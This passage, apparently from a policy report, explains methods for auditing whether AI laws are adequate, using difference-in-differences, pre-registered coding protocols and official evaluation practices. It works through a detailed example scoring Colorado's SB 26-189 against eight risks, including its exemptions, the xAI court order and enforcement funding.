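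We can separate some of these causes by comparing a place that has the law with one that lacks it. For example, one province might pass a Synthetic Voice Act while its neighbour does not.

| Voice-fraud cases per million people | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province with the Act | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Neighbour without it | 180 | 150 | −30 |

The neighbour's fall of 30 estimates what would have happened anyway, perhaps because banks got better at spotting cloned voices. The effect of the Act is the difference between the two changes:

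effect = (150 − 200) − (150 − 180) = −20

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the Act, fraud would have changed by the same amount in both provinces. Researchers can partly check this by comparing how fraud changed in each province in earlier years. The way fraud is recorded also has to stay the same. If the Act creates a website for complaints, recorded fraud may rise in that province even as actual fraud falls.

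Laws on frontier models are hard to study this way. If SB 53 makes a developer contain its agents better, people in Texas and Australia benefit as much as Californians do, so a comparison between places could show no effect even if the law worked well.

A local law on hiring tools is a better candidate, because employers can use different methods in different places. Researchers could compare how often women and minority applicants get interviews in New York City and in New Jersey, before and after enforcement of Local Law 144 began in July 2023. Wright et al. and Gerchick et al. instead counted the audits and notices that employers had posted, which measures compliance. The posted audits are hard to use for the comparison, because New Jersey employers do not have to publish any and New York City employers had little reason to before the law required it.

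## Designing a sound audit of a law's adequacy

An auditor who reads a law before choosing the tests can reach almost any verdict, because changing the list of risks or the formula that combines the scores can move the result by tens of percentage points. Medical researchers had a similar problem with drug trials, and many now register their methods before they see any results. Auditors of AI laws can likewise register their methods before they read the law.

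### What to fix before reading the duties

1. Identify the law by its bill number and official text, and set a cut-off date. Decide whether the score describes the law on that date or on a later date when more of it applies.
2. Write one list of risks from the law's stated aims and take another from an outside taxonomy.
3. Define a pass for each of the six questions. For reach, the rule might be that the duty binds whoever makes most of the decisions at issue.
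4. Choose the unit, the summary figure and any weights, and decide how to report doubtful cases.
5. Have two people score the text separately and a third settle their disputes.
6. For each risk that fails, search general law before calling it a gap.
7. Collect enforcement records, and test the scores against a random sample of incidents.
8. Send the draft to the enforcing agency, to the firms the law binds and to groups that represent the people it protects. Print their replies.

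Legal epidemiology, the study of how law affects health, has well-developed rules for the fifth step. Its researchers turn each feature of a law into a narrow question they can answer from the text, such as how many days a deadline allows. They publish the questions, the answers and the dates each law changed, so others can check whether health changed too. Some teams have two people code every record until they disagree on fewer than 5% of answers.

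That threshold is too easy to meet for rare duties, because coders who leave most provisions unmarked will agree on nearly all of them. The protocol should set its agreement threshold on the provisions that at least one coder marked.

The auditor should publish the protocol and any later changes to it, the codebook, a saved copy of the law, and every score beside the clause that supports it. A reader who disagrees about one clause can then change its score and recalculate the total. The auditor should also publish the coders' original answers, because a score agreed on after a dispute doesn't show how closely the coders were divided.

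### Who should judge what

The auditor should not depend on the law's drafters, its enforcer or the firms it binds for funding or permission to publish. The auditor also needs several kinds of expertise to answer the six questions.

| Judgment | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Does "a person doing business" include a state agency? | Lawyers |
| Did the software's score change who got the interview? | Technical experts with access to the system's records |
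| Does a refusal letter explain the decision? | People who receive such letters |
| How much remaining harm is acceptable? | The legislature |

The last row contains a basic objection to such audits, that adequacy depends on how much risk a society accepts. Two people may agree that a law cut voice fraud from 200 cases per million to 150 and still disagree about whether 150 is tolerable. The auditor can best respond by reporting the level the law reached and comparing it with a target that someone else set. If the legislature set no target, the auditor can give a conditional verdict that the law is adequate only if 150 cases per million is tolerable.

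### How governments evaluate their own laws

The European Commission evaluates EU laws against five criteria: whether a law achieved its aims (effectiveness), what that cost (efficiency), whether the aims still match people's needs (relevance), whether the law fits with other laws (coherence), and whether the member states could have done as well alone (EU added value). Coverage tables contain no information on efficiency, so an auditor who starts from one has to add data on the costs of compliance and enforcement.

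In Britain, three to five years after an act passes, a government department normally sends Parliament a memorandum on how the act has worked. A committee then decides whether to look further. This practice, called post-legislative scrutiny, brings the law back before legislators, who can amend it, but the department writes the first account of its own performance.

Under American government auditing standards, a performance audit finding has four parts: what should be happening (the criteria), what is happening (the condition), why the two differ (the cause), and what follows (the effect). Most coverage studies include at most the first two, so they don't identify the cause, which the remedy depends on.

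### The reviews required by the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has its own timetable for evaluation, mostly in Article 112. As adopted in 2024, it requires the Commission to carry out these reviews, among others:

| Due | Subject |
|---|---|
| Every year after the Act entered into force in August 2024 | Whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| August 2, 2028, then every four years | Whether to add high-risk areas or transparency duties, or strengthen supervision |
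| August 2, 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including whether enforcement needs a new EU agency |
| August 2, 2031 | Enforcement |

By December 2026 only the yearly assessment had come due, in 2025 and 2026. The Commission asked the public in the summer of 2025 whether either list needed changes, and the Digital Omnibus added new bans a year later, but neither of these is the assessment. The Commission has to send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, so an auditor should mark this duty as met only after locating the findings for both years.

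The 2028 reports have to consider national regulators' funding and staff and the fines they have imposed, which is evidence about enforcement that the Act's text can't provide. But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, leaving little time to gather this evidence. By the August 2028 deadline, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will have applied for eight months instead of two years, and those for AI inside regulated products will start that same day. If the review dates stand, the first full evaluation will have almost no evidence about the Act's strictest duties.

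The Commission reviews the Act, but it also proposed the Act and enforces part of it through its AI Office. An independent audit is therefore still needed, though it can usefully draw on the Commission's reviews.

### An official audit of New York City

The New York State Comptroller does not answer to the city, so the office is better placed to criticise it. On August 27, 2026, the Comptroller published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of how city agencies govern their own use of AI. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the city had "partially implemented" all three recommendations from the 2023 audit. The city had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools, its procedures for checking data quality, accuracy and bias, or its definition of acceptable use.

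Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the evidence is also incomplete, because the city has no full inventory of its AI tools and relies on agencies to report what they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but agencies may still have left some out.

Checking the same recommendations again three years later is good practice, and few studies of AI law do anything similar. The label "partially implemented" is less helpful because it covers both a task that is 10% done and one that is 90% done. Splitting each recommendation into separate tasks, as Stanford's researchers did with the Biden order, would show how much of it has been done.

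The cut-off date matters here too, because the Comptroller's August report describes the city as of April, and a city law required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June. The report therefore can't show whether the city met that deadline. According to Route Fifty, City Hall had budgeted six positions for the office and announced nothing further.

### Finding Colorado's AI law

Colorado's AI law is a good case for the full procedure, starting with the question of which text to read.

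| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Colorado enacts SB 24-205, due to start on February 1, 2026 |
| August 2025 | Legislators postpone it to June 30, 2026 |
| April 27, 2026 | A federal magistrate judge halts enforcement in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI |
| May 14, 2026 | The governor signs SB 26-189, which replaces the 2024 text |
| October 26, 2026 | The attorney general holds a hearing on draft rules |
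| January 1, 2027 | The new duties start |

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was one of the most detailed AI laws in the United States, but it never took effect, so an auditor who scored its text would be measuring protections that nobody received. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists what the replacement dropped, including compulsory risk-management programs, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care.

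The start date is easy to get wrong. Under the signed text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the duties apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, whether or not the attorney general has finished the rules. Only a few provisions, mainly on rulemaking and funding, took effect in May 2026. But Colorado General Assembly's web page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists an "Effective Date" of May 14, 2026, so software that copied that field would record the duties as already in force. Davis Polk writes that the law starts on January 1 provided the attorney general finishes the rules by then, a condition the signed text does not contain.

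A second new law on chatbots belongs to the same part of the state code. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) places it in section 6-1-1708, which SB 26-189 also uses for its exemptions. A record that cites only that section number is therefore ambiguous. The scores below cover only SB 26-189.

### Eight risks in the Colorado law

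SB 26-189 regulates automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings or other output used in decisions about people. Developers must document their tools. Deployers, the organisations that use them, must notify people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe it in plain language and explain the software's role. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request a human review.

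The law's clearest statement of aims is a declaration that the rules should ensure people get "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions". It has no purpose clause, and its closing clause on public peace, health and safety names no particular risk. Consequential decisions fall into seven domains, which gives seven risks. In each, software contributes to an adverse decision and the person cannot find out how. The eighth risk is unlawful discrimination, which was the main subject of the 2024 act and which the new law still mentions in a section on liability.

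In this example, a risk passes the second question if the law addresses it by requiring or forbidding conduct. It passes the third if the duty to explain binds whoever makes most of the decisions in that domain.

| Risk | Duty in this law? | Does it reach most decision-makers? |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained decisions on jobs | Yes | Yes, employers of any size |
| On housing | Yes | Yes |
| On loans | Yes | Yes, though one notice can satisfy both this law and federal credit law |
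| On education | Yes | Uncertain: schools may be able to rely on their existing student-records procedures |
| On public benefits and services | Yes | Uncertain: a deployer is "a person doing business in Colorado" |
| On insurance | Yes | No, the law deems most insurers compliant |
| On health care | Yes | No, most providers are exempt except as employers |
| Unlawful discrimination | No, the law only allocates fault under existing law | – |

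A lawyer needs to review the uncertain entry on public services. An agency that decides who gets benefits may not be "doing business", but if it isn't, the legislature had little reason to list government services as a domain. According to *SB 26-189* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026), legislative analysts assumed that agencies would comply. Officials also disagreed about the previous act. The Judicial Department asked for seven posts to apply that act to a system that scores people on probation, according to the *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025), but legislators funded half a post.

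The insurance exemption is broader than Armstrong and Vivek describe. They say it applies to insurers that already comply with the state's insurance rules. Under the signed text, an insurer counts as compliant if it is "subject to" those rules, so on a literal reading it could break them and keep the exemption.

How widely Colorado's law applies is also uncertain in every domain. It applies only if the software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. That definition is wider than New York City's. A score that counts for a third of a hiring decision, equal to an interview and a work sample, is probably covered by Colorado's law but not the city's. But the attorney general's first draft rules asked the public to choose between two competing tests, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for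 AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). The choice will not remove a domain from the table, but it could change how many people in each domain receive an explanation.

### From eight risks to somewhere between none and five

| Question | Risks that clearly remain | Risks that remain if every doubt favours the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the risk named? | 8 | 8 |
| 2. Is there an operative duty? | 7 | 7 |
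| 3. Does it reach the source? | 3 | 5 |
| 4. Can anyone enforce it on January 1, 2027? | 0 | 5 |
| 5. Is it enforced? | No evidence yet | No evidence yet |
| 6. Does harm fall? | No evidence yet | No evidence yet |

These scores come from a single reading of the signed text, so a real audit would need a second coder to repeat the scoring. The fourth row has a single value of zero for December 2026 because none of the duties has started by then.

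The count of zero enforceable duties for January depends on the court. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) explains that the April order halts enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days after final rules are adopted to make that request, and those rules can be for a replacement law. Armstrong and Vivek read the order as halting enforcement of any law that amends the 2024 act. If they are right and the order stands, the attorney general cannot enforce any of the duties on January 1. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) adds that violations during the halt are shielded from penalties, so a landlord who refuses a tenant in January without explanation might never be fined.

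If the order does not apply to the new law, three to five risks pass. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, and the duty to explain has a deadline and required contents, so it is specific enough to breach. The same court order affects every duty, so the number of passing risks cannot be one or two. The auditor should report both outcomes, because an average would be meaningless.

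Judged by the first question alone, Colorado's law covers 100% of the risks it names. After the third question, the figure falls to between 38% and 63%. After the fourth, it is either zero or still between 38% and 63%.

The contrast helps answer another objection, that scores encourage legislators to write laws that score well. Adding a sentence about manipulation would give Colorado a ninth named risk without imposing a duty on anyone. It would not change the third row, which requires a duty on a party with the power to object to it, or the fifth, which requires enforcement cases. Reporting a separate result for each question makes such padding easy to see. A drafter could still write a law that passes the first four questions and rely on nobody enforcing it, and an auditor would not discover this until enforcement records were available.

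### Counting the rest of Colorado's law

Colorado does not necessarily need three more AI duties just because three of the eight risks clearly fail by the third question. Critics often object that coverage scores treat every blank as a defect, even though general law may deal with the risk better. Discrimination is the clearest example, because the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act already applies whether or not an employer uses software. SB 26-189 leaves that act in place and voids contracts in which a developer or deployer shifts the cost of its own discrimination to the other. In December 2026, an audit of Colorado's law as a whole would therefore pass discrimination on the fourth question, while an audit of the AI law alone would give it zero.

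An exemption is not evidence that another law covers the risk, so the auditor should search for that other law and test it in the same way. Colorado's insurance code forbids unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms, but the risk in the table is an unexplained decision. On that risk, SB 26-189 says only that the insurance commissioner "may" adopt rules on notices, so the auditor should record insurance as a possible gap until the commissioner does. In health care, exempt providers must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and more detail if software helps decide who gets financial assistance. A patient whom software moved down a waiting list would learn very little from the general notice.

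Some people will think even the duties that pass go too far. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations, and complains that the state has published no figures on the cost of compliance. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

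An audit can estimate what each proposal would do, but it cannot determine which side has the right tolerance for risk. Suppose software scores 10,000 unsuccessful job applicants a year. A broad test of material influence would cover 9,000 of them, and a narrow one would cover 4,000. Legislators could then weigh the value of 5,000 additional explanations against the cost of writing them. The Chamber's complaint about missing figures is fair under the EU's efficiency criterion.

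### Evidence to collect before January

The fifth question will be hard to answer in Colorado's favour with the money available. *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (McLeer, 2026) reports that the estimate of new staff for the attorney general's office fell from 0.8 of a post to 0.4, at a cost of $46,190. That post is for writing the rules, and Armstrong and Vivek expect no added staff in the following year. Complaints about automated decisions will compete with the office's other consumer cases. The office has also said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that it has not defined the phrase.

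Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has filed and how many chances to cure a violation it has offered. This is better than anything New York City's hiring law requires. But the reporting duty is in the subsection on cure periods, which expires on January 1, 2030. Unless legislators renew it, there will be only two reports, and neither will cover the period after firms lose the right to a 60-day cure. An auditor should plan to request records from that period directly.

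The sixth question needs a baseline from before the law starts. The auditor could collect refusal letters from Colorado employers, landlords and lenders in December 2026 and again a year later, then ask people who have recently been turned down what role they think software played in each decision. If more of them answer correctly for the later letters, and letters from a comparable state do not improve as much, the law has probably made decisions easier to understand. California would be a bad comparison because its own rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).
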